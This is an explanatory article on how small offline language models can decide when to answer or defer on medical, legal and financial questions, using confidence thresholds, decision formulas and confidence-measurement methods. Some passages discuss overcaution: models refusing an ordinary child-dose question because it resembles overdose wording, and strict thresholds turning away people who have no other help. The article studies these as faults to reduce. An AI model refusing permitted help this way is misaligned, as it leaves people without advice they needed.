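# Calibrated deferral in offline small models that give medical, legal and financial advice

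## What an offline assistant is and which safeguards it lacks

An offline assistant is a language model that runs entirely on the user's own phone or computer, so no company sees the questions or answers. People ask it much the same questions as any other chatbot, including some about illness, disputes with landlords and retirement savings, where a wrong answer can do lasting damage. A hosted chatbot, which runs on its provider's machines, has other checks for when the model gets something wrong. An offline assistant lacks these, so the model and its app must decide by themselves whether to answer, express doubt, ask for more information or send the user to a doctor, lawyer or adviser. Calibrated deferral bases this decision on a measured probability that the assistant's answer is right. The assistant answers when that probability is high enough and otherwise directs the user to someone better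 placed to help.

### Models that fit on a phone

A language model consists mostly of parameters, or weights, which are numbers that training adjusts and the device uses to predict the next piece of text. A small model has up to about 10 billion parameters. *Second Guess* (Aravindan and Kejriwal, 2026), a study of how small models can signal uncertainty, uses the same limit. This limit is a convention, but it roughly matches what an ordinary phone or laptop can hold in memory.

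Even then the fit is tight. Developers usually publish a model with 16 bits, or two bytes, for each weight, so 8 billion parameters take up about 16 gigabytes of memory, more than most phones have. Quantization stores each weight in fewer bits. With four bits, a weight can take only 16 values, so the conversion program divides the weights into small blocks (of 64, for instance), finds the range of each block, and rounds every weight to the nearest of 16 values across that range. Nissen, Zagar and colleagues (2025), in *Medicine on the Edge*, measured between 4.6 and 4.7 gigabytes for models of 8 billion parameters after quantization to four bits. Rounding loses information, which can reduce accuracy and make the model's confidence a less reliable guide to whether it is correct.

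Google counted more than 400 million downloads of its Gemma models by April 2026, when it released the fourth generation. Its announcement, *Gemma 4*, describes two versions that run completely offline on phones, E2B and E4B, named for the "effective" 2 and 4 billion parameters they activate in use. According to The Decoder's *Google's Gemma 4 puts free agentic AI on your phone*, the smaller one needs a phone with 6 gigabytes of memory and the larger one 8. In June, *Introducing Gemma 4 12B* (Lacombe and Martins, 2026) presented a laptop version just above the limit for a small model, and Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4* page lists two larger ones for computers with a strong graphics card.

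A phone owner can try the E2B and E4B versions in Google's free AI Edge Gallery app. Laptop users usually load and run the model file with a program such as Ollama, LM Studio or llama.cpp. Manufacturers also build models into phones. The Next Web (2026) reported that Gemini Nano 4, Google's next built-in model for Android, is based on E2B and E4B. In July, Google released a Gemma 4 variant for its Pixel 10 phones that it says allows offline conversations "even at 30,000 feet" (quoted in 9to5Google).

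The Chinese company Alibaba publishes a competing model, Qwen3.5, in versions with 4 billion and 9 billion parameters. VentureBeat reported that the 9-billion version scored 81.2 on a multilingual test of general knowledge, while OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b, which is about thirteen times as large, scored 78.2. Alibaba's newest open model is also for local use, according to TechNode's *Alibaba opens Qwen4-35B-A3B with multimodal input and million-token context* (2026). But its 35 billion parameters take up more than 17 gigabytes even at four bits each, which is too much for a phone.

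Google released MedGemma 2, a model for medicine, on 3 December 2026. *Introducing MedGemma 2* (Mohta and Golden, 2026) offers it to developers of clinical tools "for servers or offline devices". The small version correctly answers 82.3% of the questions in MedQA, a collection of multiple-choice questions from medical licensing exams, up from 69.1% for its predecessor (Redacción Médica, *MedGemma 2*, 2026). Phones run a compressed build of 4 to 5 gigabytes, for which Google has given speeds (18.2 tokens, or pieces of words, per second on a Pixel 11 Pro) but no accuracy scores, according to *Google Launches MedGemma 2, Its Most Advanced Open Health AI Model Yet* (Faisal, 2026). The 82.3% is therefore presumably the uncompressed model's score, and anyone who ships the phone build has to measure its accuracy themselves.

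### What phones managed in 2025

Early in 2025, Nissen and colleagues ran 14 open models of 1 to 8 billion parameters, nearly all quantized to four bits, on four iPhones and two iPads. The models (Llama 3, Phi 3, Qwen 2 and medical variants) are mostly from 2024, so the scores are now out of date. They were tested on AMEGA, a set of 20 patient cases with open questions about diagnosis and treatment. OpenAI's GPT-4o scored the answers, giving up to 50 points per case for following medical guidelines, for a maximum of 1,000.

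Two medical models with 8 billion parameters, Aloe and Med42, scored highest, with 491 and 490 points. Phi 3 mini, a general-purpose model less than half their size, scored 465, and the smallest Llama, with 1 billion parameters, scored 257. Medical training did not reliably raise scores. One medical model with 8 billion parameters came last with 110 points, and another scored 132 points below the ordinary Llama 3.1 of the same size. Some answers were written as lettered options although the questions offered none, which Nissen and colleagues attribute to exam questions in the training data. The top score was less than half the available points, which is hard to reconcile with their claim that the models show "a high degree of medical accuracy", even if some of the missing points reflect omissions rather than errors.

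The hardware results are less dated. Memory restricted which models the phones could run more than processing speed did. Apple's operating system closes any app that exceeds a fixed memory allowance, which was 2.25 gigabytes on an iPhone 13 and 5.94 on an iPhone 15 Pro, so the iPhone 13 could run only models with 1 billion parameters. The models generated 11 to 30 tokens per second, which is faster than most people read, but two of the phones slowed to about half their normal speed when they got hot. This slowdown matters for any method that estimates confidence by running the model several times. Nissen and colleagues did not measure confidence or abstention, so it is still unknown whether anything on the phone could have distinguished the bad answers from the good ones.

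### Hosted and offline safeguards

Three people, each alone with an assistant, ask for advice. A parent asks how much liquid painkiller to give a feverish four-year-old. The right dose depends on the child's weight and the strength of the liquid, and the parent has mentioned neither. A tenant who has found an eviction notice on the door asks whether the date on it is final. The answer depends on where the tenant lives, what kind of notice it is and how many days have passed. A 56-year-old worker wants to draw a pension early. The right advice depends on tax, the scheme's rules and the lasting cut in later income, and some of the rules may have changed since the model's training ended.

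Suppose the model regularly confuses two strengths of the same children's medicine. On a hosted service, a filter, often a second model, can detect questions about children's doses and hold back the reply. If the filter misses them, the provider may still have the conversations in its logs. Once a few parents complain, staff can search those logs, find the same mistake in hundreds of conversations and add a rule that corrects it for every user by the next morning. With an offline model, each phone holds its own copy of the weights, so the mistake recurs for as long as the owner keeps the file. The developer may never hear of it, because each parent sees only one answer and has nothing to compare it with.

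| Safeguard | What a hosted service can do | What remains offline |
|---|---|---|
| Filtering questions and answers | Run a large separate model on every message | A filter small enough to share the device's memory |
| Logging | Keep exchanges and return to them after a complaint | A record on the device, if the app keeps one |
| Noticing a pattern of harm | Compare thousands of conversations | Nothing, unless users report problems themselves |
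| Involving a human | Have staff review a conversation, or pass the user on to a person | A name or telephone number on the screen |
| Correcting the model | Change it once for everybody, overnight | An update that each user has to receive and install |

The middle column lists what a provider can do, and providers differ in how much of it they do. The last column isn't quite empty either, because an app that goes online now and then can fetch a new version, and a developer can ship a filter with the model. But somebody who has loaded the bare weights into llama.cpp has neither. The main safeguard left to the maker of an open model is the licence. The Decoder reported that Google's terms for MedGemma 1.5, the predecessor of the current version, require approval as a medical device before anyone uses the weights for direct diagnosis or treatment. Google DeepMind says on its page for the earlier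 MedGemma models that their outputs are not meant to directly inform decisions about patients. Such terms bind the developer who builds an app and may also affect legal responsibility, but they don't help the parent who has already got a number from the model. Google also expects clinicians to check the output of tools built on MedGemma 2, but a parent at home has no clinician to do this.

Small models would also benefit most from outside checks. Aravindan and Kejriwal point out that these models tend to be more overconfident than large ones and often work without supervision in places where a wrong answer has direct consequences.

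People have good reasons to accept all this. The tenant may not want a company to hold a record of unpaid rent, and the worker may not want to share the salary and pension balance needed for a useful answer. Hospitals have the same concern on a larger scale, and Google Research's *MedGemma* page lists privacy and institutional policy among the reasons to run a model locally. Running offline also saves money. Once the user has the phone, a further question uses only some battery charge, and the developer pays for no servers, so an app can be free without advertising or a subscription. The assistant also works without a network, such as on a plane or in a rural clinic. Some users would otherwise get no answer that night, which is a reason for the assistant not to decline too readily.

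The provider cannot see the conversation, which keeps it private but also prevents the provider from catching errors such as a wrong dose. An app could let users report bad answers, but this helps only with errors they recognise. For other errors, the decision whether to answer has to provide most of the protection that a hosted service gets from several checks.

### One hundred questions

Suppose an assistant receives 100 questions. For each one, the device computes a confidence signal, a number meant to track how likely the model's answer is to be right. The developer has set a threshold of 0.5, so the assistant answers if the signal is above 0.5 and declines if it is below.

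| Confidence | Questions | Model has the right answer | Model has a wrong answer | What the assistant does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 50 | 45 | 5 | answers |
| 0.55 | 20 | 11 | 9 | answers |
| 0.30 | 30 | 9 | 21 | declines |

Coverage is the share of questions that the assistant answers, here 70 out of 100, or 70%. Selective risk is the share of those answers that are wrong, here 5 + 9 = 14 out of 70, or 20%. Without a threshold, the assistant would have answered all 100 questions and got 35 wrong. But the threshold also caused 9 false abstentions, shown in the bottom row, which are questions the assistant declined although the model had the right answer.

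The model in the table is well calibrated, meaning that its stated confidence matches how often it is right. Of its 50 answers at 0.90 confidence, 45 are correct, which is 90%. If only 30 had been correct, the model would have been overconfident. The assistant would still have answered the same 70 questions, but 29 of its answers would have been wrong instead of 14, and the screen would have looked the same. Calibration alone is not enough to separate right answers from wrong ones. A model that gave all 100 questions a confidence of 0.65 would be perfectly calibrated, since 65 of its answers are right, but no threshold could tell them apart from the other 35.

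Raising the threshold to 0.6 removes the middle row from the answers. Coverage falls to 50% and selective risk to 10%, while false abstentions rise from 9 to 20. Whether that is an improvement depends on how one counts. Aravindan and Kejriwal use a measure called composite risk, which adds wrong answers and false abstentions and divides the sum by all questions:

composite risk = (wrong answers + false abstentions) / all questions

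This gives (14 + 9) / 100 = 23% at the lower threshold and (5 + 20) / 100 = 25% at the higher one, so the stricter assistant is slightly worse by this measure. The formula treats a wrong answer and a withheld right one as equally bad, which may be fair for a quiz but seems doubtful for questions about a child's medicine. They also report an error rate, which divides the number of errors by all questions (14% at the lower threshold). Readers can easily mistake this for selective risk, which divides the same 14 errors by only the 70 questions answered (20%).

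For the 30 questions in the bottom row, an assistant abstains if it only tells the parent that it cannot give a dose. If it adds that a pharmacist can work out the dose from the child's weight and the label on the bottle, it defers, which means that it abstains and directs the user to a person or source better placed to answer. An offline assistant cannot place the call or look up which pharmacy is open, so its recommendations must already be in the app or be general enough to apply anywhere. Sometimes it is best to ask a question before answering or deferring. The parent has not given the child's weight, and asking for it may turn a low-confidence case into one that the model can handle.

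### Ignorance and refusal

Declining for lack of knowledge differs from refusing a harmful request, although both can produce the same sentence. A model refuses to explain how to poison somebody because of what the user might do with a correct answer, whereas it abstains on the child's dose because its answer might be incorrect. A model that made no mistakes would still refuse the first request, but it would answer the second once it had the child's weight and the strength of the liquid.

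A question about a dose shares much of its vocabulary with a question about an overdose, so a small model that has learned to refuse dangerous topics may refuse a parent asking about a dose, regardless of whether its answer would have been correct. Someone who only counts refusals would mistake this for caution. If the model would have answered correctly, the refusal is a false abstention, and lowering the confidence threshold will not prevent it because the refusal did not depend on the confidence signal.

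## When declining is better than answering

An assistant should decline when the user would probably be better off without its answer. That depends on how likely the answer is to be right, how much damage a wrong one would do, and where else the user could turn. In 1970 C. K. Chow published a rule for this choice in pattern recognition, where a program sorts inputs such as handwritten letters into classes and can reject the doubtful ones. *Optimal Strategies for Reject Option Classifiers* (Franc, Prusa and Voracek, 2023) restates the rule, which is that the program should reject an input when the expected loss from classifying it exceeds a fixed penalty for rejecting it.

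### The threshold formula

For a piece of advice, let b be the benefit of a right answer, h the harm of a wrong one and d the loss from getting no answer, all measured on the same scale. If the answer is right with probability p, then:

value of answering = p × b − (1 − p) × h

value of declining = −d

Answering is better when p × b − (1 − p) × h is greater than −d. Adding h to both sides and dividing by b + h gives the rule:

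answer if p > (h − d) / (b + h)

Chow counted every error as a loss of 1 (h = 1) and gave no credit for a right answer (b = 0). The threshold is then 1 − d, so a program that loses 0.2 by rejecting should answer only when it is more than 80% likely to be right. Ravikumar (2026), in *The Missing "I Don't Know"*, writes the rule for any three rewards and notes that multiplying them all by the same positive number, or adding the same amount to each, leaves the threshold unchanged. A developer therefore only has to judge how much worse one outcome is than another, without expressing a child's illness in money. The developer can use the same three values as training rewards.

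Suppose a wrong dose does nine times as much harm as a right one does good, so b = 1 and h = 9. A parent who can walk to an open pharmacy loses nothing if the assistant declines, so d = 0 and the threshold is 9/10 = 0.9. At that level, the benefit of nine right answers equals the harm of one wrong answer. Another parent asks the same question late at night and can't reach a doctor or pharmacist. For this parent, going without an answer does 4 units of harm, so d = 4 and the threshold is (9 − 4)/10 = 0.5. If the model has a 70% chance of being right, the assistant should decline to answer the parent near the pharmacy and answer the other one.

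Doctors reason in a similar way when they decide whether to treat a patient. In a 1975 *New England Journal of Medicine* paper, Pauker and Kassirer asked how probable a disease must be before treatment is worth its risks. *Should Malaria Treatment Be Guided by a Point of Care Rapid Test?* describes their work and extends the threshold to other decisions, such as referring a patient to a higher level of care. According to *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine*, clinicians may treat malaria even when it is not very probable, because it can kill quickly, but they want to be nearly certain of a cancer before starting chemotherapy.

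### Why one threshold cannot suit everyone

The table uses the hundred questions from the earlier example to show how a single setting affects the two parents. It totals the benefits and losses across all the questions, with b = 1 and h = 9.

| Setting | Questions answered | Total if help is near (d = 0) | Total if no help is in reach (d = 4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer everything | 100 | −250 | −250 |
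| Threshold 0.5 | 70 | −70 | −190 |
| Threshold 0.6 | 50 | 0 | −200 |
| Decline everything | 0 | 0 | −400 |

The stricter threshold is best for people with help nearby, and the looser one is best for people without it. The left-hand total also shows that, for someone with a pharmacist next door and this much to lose from a mistake, a model that answers half the questions is no more useful than one that answers none.

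The composite risk that Aravindan and Kejriwal use weighs both kinds of error equally, so it favors answering whenever p, the probability that the answer is correct, is above 0.5, regardless of the user or subject. Ravikumar argues that no single threshold fits every domain and proposes that leaderboards publish results across a range of thresholds, so that developers can compare models according to how serious a failure would be in their own application.

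It remains unclear who should set the threshold in a finished app. The developer can measure how often the model is wrong and ask clinicians or lawyers how bad the mistakes are. But the developer doesn't bear the loss when the assistant declines, and may set the threshold too high to avoid lawsuits or too low to keep people using the app. Users know their own circumstances, but few parents could choose sensibly between thresholds of 0.5 and 0.9, and a parent who picks the lower one accepts a risk for the child.

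The developer could reasonably set b and h for each kind of question, with professional advice, while the user supplies the facts that determine d. For example, the app can ask "Can you speak to a pharmacist or doctor tonight?", which anyone can answer, and convert the reply into a threshold. It should do this in code, because a model may not follow a threshold stated in its prompt.

Some developers will be reluctant to set a value for d. Franc and colleagues acknowledge that d is hard to set when the losses from declining and from an error are in different units, and they analyse two alternatives. A developer can fix the highest acceptable selective risk and answer as many questions as possible within it, or fix the coverage and make the selective risk as low as possible. They prove that the best policy in all three cases is to answer when the expected loss is below some cut-off, though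 at the cut-off itself the assistant may have to answer a random share of the questions. In the hundred questions, a limit of 10% wrong answers gives the same 50 answers as the stricter setting. Such a limit is easier to explain to a clinician than a value for d, but it doesn't avoid the judgement, because it takes no account of what happens to the people whose questions the assistant declined.

All of these rules also need p to be accurate. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off when the estimated probabilities contain errors. If answers with a stated confidence of 0.90 were right only 60% of the time, each would meet the 0.9 threshold and appear to break even, but would lose 3 on average (0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 9).

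### When some errors are much worse than others

Some wrong answers do more harm than others, although this section has so far treated them as equally harmful. A slightly low dose may leave the child feverish for a few more hours, whereas a tenfold overdose can cause lasting injury. Suppose the model is 95% likely to be right about each of two questions. On the first, any error would be a slightly low dose, with a harm of 2. On the second, there is a 4% chance of a slightly low dose and a 1% chance of a tenfold overdose, with a harm of 200.

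slightly low doses only: 0.95 × 1 − 0.05 × 2 = 0.85

with a chance of overdose: 0.95 × 1 − 0.04 × 2 − 0.01 × 200 = −1.13

When help is nearby, the assistant should answer if the only risk is too low a dose and decline if an overdose is possible, even though an error is equally likely in both cases. If it had used the average harm of 9, it would have answered both. Chow's original rule could not make this distinction because it treated all errors alike. The general version that Franc and colleagues use multiplies the loss from each possible error by its probability, adds the results, and compares the total with the loss from declining.

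The harm a wrong answer could do can also change which answer the assistant should give. Suppose the model assigns a 70% probability to the tenant having 14 days to respond to an eviction notice and 30% to 7 days. A tenant who relies on the 14-day answer but has only 7 days could lose the home. Telling the tenant to act within 7 days would, at worst, make them hurry unnecessarily.

A confidence signal usually estimates only the probability that an answer is right, not how the remaining probability divides among the possible errors. A developer can approximate the rule by sorting questions by the severity of their worst plausible mistake. Questions about how to store a medicine can then have a lower confidence threshold for answering than questions about how much of it to give.

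### Learning to defer to an expert

Chow's rule assigns a fixed penalty to rejecting a case, but the actual harm depends on what happens to the case afterwards. Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017), in *Predict Responsibly*, introduced learning to defer to account for this. Their model either makes a prediction or outputs PASS, which leaves the decision to an outside decision-maker, such as a doctor. Training minimises the combined errors of the model and the decision-maker. The method reduces to ordinary rejection if the decision-maker's expected loss is the same on every case, which it usually isn't. Their example is a model that often misses a type of melanoma without pigment. Ordinary rejection would pass these cases to the doctor, but if the doctor misses them even more often, the model should make the prediction despite its uncertainty.

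In *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, Mozannar and Sontag (2020) formalize the choice between answering and deferring. When all errors count equally and consulting the expert carries no penalty, the best policy is to defer whenever the expert is at least as likely to be right as the model. To train such a system, they add "defer" to the list of possible classes and reward that output on training examples that the expert got right. They prove that, given unlimited data and a flexible enough model, this training yields the best policy. The method should suit small models. Mozannar and Sontag expect the largest gains where data or model capacity is limited, because deferral lets a limited model concentrate on the cases that the expert handles badly.

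Their policy fits into the threshold formula. If the expert is right with probability q and consulting them costs c, declining has a value of q × b − (1 − q) × h − c, and the rule becomes:

answer if p > q − c / (b + h)

If the user can ask a pharmacist who is right 98% of the time, without delay or expense, the model should answer only when its chance of being right is above 0.98. The threshold was 0.9 when declining did no harm but gave the user no help. It is higher here because declining leads the user to a good answer.

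Later research has relaxed many of the conditions. *No Need for Learning to Defer?* (Bary, Macq and Petit, 2025) reviews methods that choose among several experts, limit each one's workload or handle experts absent from the training data. *Learning To Defer To A Population With Limited Demonstrations* (Ramgolam, Carneiro and Chen, 2025) describes a method that adapts to a new expert using a small number of that person's past decisions. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues, 2026) puts deferred questions in a queue, so the cost of deferring grows with the backlog and the threshold falls. Once the queue is full, the system has to answer. In a simulation with 50,000 medical exam questions and Qwen3-4B, a small model, allowing for the queue mattered whenever the experts could not clear each deferred question before the next one arrived.

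All these methods assume that a deferred case reaches an expert. Mozannar and Sontag call this "query access to an expert", and even in the work of Saketos and colleagues, where deferred questions wait in a queue, each one eventually gets an answer, which is assumed to be correct. An offline assistant has no such queue. It can refer the user to a pharmacist, but the user then has to find one, get there and repeat the details. The assistant also never receives the outcome. The system with the queue uses experts' replies to deferred questions to estimate how reliable its model is, but the developer of an offline assistant has to establish this before release.

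The decision to decline should therefore take into account how often people go on to seek help elsewhere. NHS 111 is a telephone service in England whose staff direct callers to suitable care. Nakubulwa, Greenfield and colleagues (2022), in *To what extent do callers follow the advice given*, linked its London calls from 2013 to 2017 to records of emergency and out-of-hours care. Callers followed the advice in 49% of the cases where it was recorded. The rate was 81% for those told to look after themselves, 43% for those sent to an emergency department and 35% for those sent to a general practitioner or other local care. The last figure is probably too low, because the data covered only out-of-hours contacts with general practitioners, so someone who saw their own doctor the next morning would count as not having sought care. For online symptom checkers, *A scoping review on the use and usefulness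 of online symptom checkers* found studies with rates between 57% and 67.5% and described the evidence as very limited.

Suppose the assistant sends parents to the pharmacist, but only half of them go, and the other half do nothing and lose 4. The right threshold is 0.98 for those who go and 0.5 for those who don't. If the assistant cannot tell them apart, it should use the midpoint, 0.74. This example probably overstates the loss, since some people ignore a referral because they have recovered. But a developer who assumes that every referral succeeds will set the threshold much too high.

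### Responses between an answer and a refusal

The formula compares only answering and declining, but an assistant has other choices. The table applies each choice to the parent's question about the painkiller.

| Response | When it fits | For the child's dose |
|---|---|---|
| Answer | Confidence is well above the threshold | The amount, with the weight and strength used to work it out |
| Answer with doubt | Confidence is just above the threshold and the user can check | The amount, and a request to compare it with the label first |
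| Ask for a missing fact | The answer depends on something the user can supply | "What does the child weigh, and what strength is on the bottle?" |
| Give general information and a safe first step | Confidence is too low and help is some way off | Why weight and strength matter, and advice to follow the label and not add another product with the same ingredient |
| Refer | Confidence is too low and help is in reach | A pharmacist, with a note of the child's weight, the product and the last dose |
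| Direct to emergency help | There are signs of danger, whatever the confidence | The emergency number, if the child is hard to wake, struggles to breathe or may have had too much already |

The model has to check for danger before it compares its confidence with the threshold. It could be 99% sure of the dose for a child who needs an ambulance, and even a correct answer would only delay help.

Without the child's weight and the medicine's strength, the model might have only a 30% chance of being right, and answering would have a value of −6 (0.3 × 1 − 0.7 × 9). If knowing both facts would raise the chance to 95%, answering after asking for them has a value of 0.5, compared with 0 for declining when a pharmacist is near. Adjusting the threshold for answering could not produce this gain. Even if only half of parents know their child's weight, asking is worth 0.25 on average, as long as the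 assistant declines for the rest and the burden of asking is smaller than that.

General information reduces the loss from getting no answer. If a safe first step halves that loss from 4 to 2, the threshold for the parent without help rises from 0.5 to 0.7, so the assistant can be more cautious when it has a better fallback. Expressing doubt lowers h instead, because a parent who checks the label will catch some of the wrong doses, but it doesn't help a parent who gives the dose without checking.

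Tang, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Single Turn*, surveyed 53 users and mental health professionals and interviewed 16 about refusals by chatbots that people use for mental health support. Users wanted the chatbot to ask what they meant before it refused. Professionals described assessing suicide risk in steps, asking about a plan and then about the means to carry it out, and raising their level of concern with each answer. One man had mentioned that alcohol tired him more as he got older, and the chatbot told him to speak to a doctor. "I know I can see a doctor. I'm not stupid," he said. Another user, who lived ten minutes from a hospital and crisis centre, was angry when ChatGPT told him to seek help but later decided that it had been right. These are a few people's accounts, mostly of refusals on safety grounds rather than for lack of knowledge, but they fit the idea that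 the value of a referral depends on the help the person can reach.

### People with nowhere else to go

One objection to deferral is that a cautious assistant prevents some wrong answers but also turns away people who have no professional to ask, such as those who live far from a hospital. On this view, caution protects people who already have a doctor and leaves the others without advice.

Survey evidence partly supports the objection. In a study with the health organisation West Health, Gallup asked more than 5,500 American adults in late 2025 about using AI for health advice. Among users earning less than $24,000 a year, 32% had turned to AI because they could not pay for a doctor's visit, compared with 2% of those earning $180,000 or more. About four in ten users wanted help outside normal business hours, according to PBS. In a separate survey by the health policy organisation KFF, 18%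 of users gave the lack of a regular doctor or an available appointment as a major reason for using AI, as did 38% of those under 30.

Legal help is even scarcer. A British government survey of 10,324 people in 2023 found that half had had a legal problem in the previous 18 months and only 5% of these had gone to a solicitors' firm, according to Legal Futures' *Only 5% of people with legal problems seek advice from solicitor*. In an earlier survey, covered in the same outlet's *Just 10% of people with legal problems turn to a solicitor*, people in households with at least £60,000 a year had a 17% chance of getting formal legal help, compared with 7% for those in households with less than £15,000.

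In the example of the hundred questions, a well-meaning developer could unintentionally bring about the result that the objection describes. Moving the threshold from 0.5 to 0.6 raises the total by 70 for people with help nearby and lowers it by 10 for people without it. A developer who maximises the total over all users would choose the stricter setting unless more than seven in eight of them lack access to help, even though that setting leaves those without access worse off.

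But the objection doesn't justify answering everything. In the table, people without help did worse with an assistant that answered all hundred questions (−250) than with either threshold. Lack of access also makes mistakes more harmful, because no doctor will notice a wrong dose. If the harm of an error doubles to 18 for a parent with no help, the threshold rises from 0.5 to (18 − 4)/19, or about 0.74. Poor access justifies lowering the threshold only to the extent that going without an answer is worse than an uncaught error. Gallup found that people mainly use AI to supplement their care, so the choice is also less stark for most users.

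The objection is strongest against a model that uses a single strict threshold and, when it declines, only tells the user to see a professional. Asking what professional help the user can get and offering a safe first step would address much of the objection, but declining would still have drawbacks. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (2026) reports that when an AI system withheld some of its recommendations, users who rated their own expertise as low became less willing to accept its advice, even though the system had explained the policy to them. If that holds for health and legal questions, declining could also make later answers less useful to the people who depend most on guidance.

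A model may have low confidence mostly on questions from certain groups of people. A small model usually has less training data in Swahili than in English, so with the same threshold it will decline more medical questions from Swahili speakers. Ravikumar recommends reporting how often the model declines for each group and how accurate its answers are, using questions of equal difficulty. If the model is less accurate in Swahili, declining more often is appropriate, though Swahili speakers still go without help. If it is just as accurate but declines more, the confidence signal is faulty and the developer can correct it.

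## How to measure a small model's confidence on the device

The threshold rule uses p, the probability that an answer is right. A language model does not output p, so the app has to estimate it from a confidence signal. Signals differ in how many times the phone must run the model, how much of the model's internal data the app must read, and which errors they miss.

Researchers usually grade a confidence signal by its AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). This is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with a tie counting as half. A random signal scores 0.5 and a perfect one scores 1. AUROC depends only on how the signal ranks the answers, so it doesn't penalize a signal that is 20 points too high on every answer. Recalibration can correct those numbers later, but it can't fix a bad ranking. Shen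 (2026) proves in *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models* that any strictly increasing correction leaves the possible combinations of coverage and selective risk unchanged.

### Token probabilities and entropy

At each step the model assigns a probability to every token it could write next. Multiplying the probabilities of the tokens in an answer gives the probability of the whole answer. Every extra token shrinks this product, so programs often average the logarithms over the T tokens:

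average log-probability = (log p₁ + log p₂ + ... + log p_T) / T

Entropy also takes account of the tokens that the model did not write. For a single position, where the candidate tokens have probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on:

entropy = −(p₁ log₂ p₁ + p₂ log₂ p₂ + ...)

The entropy of the next-token probabilities is 0 bits if one token has all the probability and 1 bit if two tokens have half each. The device already computes these probabilities while generating text, so neither signal needs another run.

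Averaging token probabilities can hide a model's uncertainty about the one token that matters. *Towards Reliable Medical LLMs* (Ren, Zhan and colleagues, 2026), which compares 27 confidence signals on medical diagnosis, describes a case in which the model wrongly diagnosed "Anticholinergic Toxicity". The model was very uncertain about the first of the name's five tokens, "Ant", but the other four were almost inevitable after it, so the average probability was 0.754. The lowest of the five probabilities would have been a better warning.

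Each of these probabilities is also for one wording of an answer, and other wordings can mean the same thing. *Calibrating Semantic Uncertainty from Observable Language-Model Probabilities* (Dixon, 2026) gives an example in which a model assigns "urgent review" a probability of 0.45 and "immediate escalation" 0.15. After a harmless change to the prompt, the figures are 0.20 and 0.40. The most likely phrase has changed, but the probability that the case is urgent is 0.60 both times.

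It is unclear whether entropy works as a confidence signal in the smallest models. In *Can Small Language Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Mudgal (2026) tested models of 0.36 to 1 billion parameters and found an average entropy below 0.01 bits in 32 of 35 combinations of model and test, whether the answers were right or wrong. But the same models often chose different options when Mudgal ran them again, which should hardly ever happen if one option had a probability above 0.999. The measurement may have missed the token at which the model makes its choice, and each combination had only 20 to 50 questions.

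Results for newer and larger models are better. Kapikiran, Decker and Runkler (2026), in *Also Smaller Models Can Reasonably Self-Evaluate Their Confidence*, tested Ministral-3-3B, Gemma-4-E4B and Qwen3.5-9B. They sampled four answers to each question, kept the one with the highest average log-probability, and used that average as the confidence score. On 1,000 medical exam questions, the score had an AUROC of 0.69 to 0.70 in all three models. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, the AUROC was only 0.57 to 0.64, perhaps because models also assign high probability to popular falsehoods.

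The probability of the answer tokens can mislead when a model reasons at length before answering. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, ran Qwen3-8B with its reasoning mode on and off and fitted a formula that combines six signals. A higher probability for the answer tokens counted as evidence that the answer was right with reasoning off, but as evidence against it with reasoning on. The reasoning has usually settled the answer before the model writes it, so the probability mostly reflects how strongly the preceding text points to that answer.

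### Confidence stated in words

The simplest signal of confidence is a percentage that the model writes after its answer. It takes a few tokens and is available even when the app receives only text, but in most small models it is close to useless.

*Verbal Confidence Saturation in 3–9B Open-Weight Instruction-Tuned LLMs* (Cacioli, 2026) tested seven quantized models, mostly from 2024, on 524 trivia questions, using a home computer. On average, the models gave a confidence of 95% or more for 91.7% of their answers, and two never went below 50%. When ten verbal classes, from "No chance" to "Almost certain", replaced the percentage, accuracy fell below 5% for five of the seven models, apparently because the instruction to classify confidence disrupted their answering.

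Shen ran eleven quantized models, mostly from 2024, with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters on a laptop. Their accuracy ranged from 22% to 92%, but the median stated confidence was always between 0.80 and 1.00. No model of up to 8 billion parameters had an AUROC above 0.58. Some replies contained no usable number. The 1-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.2 followed the requested format in 28% of cases, although a program with looser format rules recovered a confidence from 72%.

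By contrast, *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (Meyer, Rossi and colleagues, 2026) reports AUROCs of 0.96 and 0.94 for stated confidence in two model families. These figures come from 100 trivia questions, of which one model got nine wrong and the other eight, so one more or one fewer error could change them noticeably. Rewording the request for a confidence without changing its meaning also changed 4% to 9% of the decisions at a threshold of 0.8. A developer could try stated confidence first because it needs so few resources, but will probably end up dropping it.

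### Asking the model to judge its own answer

P(True) turns the judgement into a question with two possible replies. The model writes an answer. The app then shows the model the question and that answer, asks whether the answer is correct, and reads the probabilities of "Yes" and "No" as the next token:

P(True) = p(Yes) / (p(Yes) + p(No))

The app can ask the model whether its answer is true and read the probability of a positive reply. This takes one more run, which generates a single token. The app should add up the probabilities of different spellings of the same reply, such as "true" and "True", as *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (2026) does. If the app cannot read probabilities, it can ask several times and count the positive replies, a variant that *Evaluating and Calibrating LLM Confidence on Questions with Multiple Correct Answers* (2026) includes.

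In tests by Kapikiran and colleagues, P(True) had an AUROC of 0.65 to 0.73 for three small models on general, academic and medical questions, except for a score of 0.57 for Ministral on TruthfulQA. OpenAI's GPT-4.1, a much more accurate hosted model from 2025, scored 0.62 to 0.71. So a small model can rank its answers about as well as a large one, even though it is wrong more often. But an AUROC of 0.67 means that when a right answer is compared with a wrong one, the wrong one ranks higher about a third of the time. On the medical questions, the small models wrote their own answers instead of choosing from options, and only 19% to 31% were right, so a signal this weak is unlikely to raise many of their answers above a threshold of 0.9.

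More computation sometimes improves the confidence score. The app can sample four answers, list them as options together with "None of the above", and subtract the probability of that last option from P(True) for the chosen answer. On the medical questions, this raised Ministral's AUROC from 0.65 to 0.74, but Gemma's stayed at 0.67.

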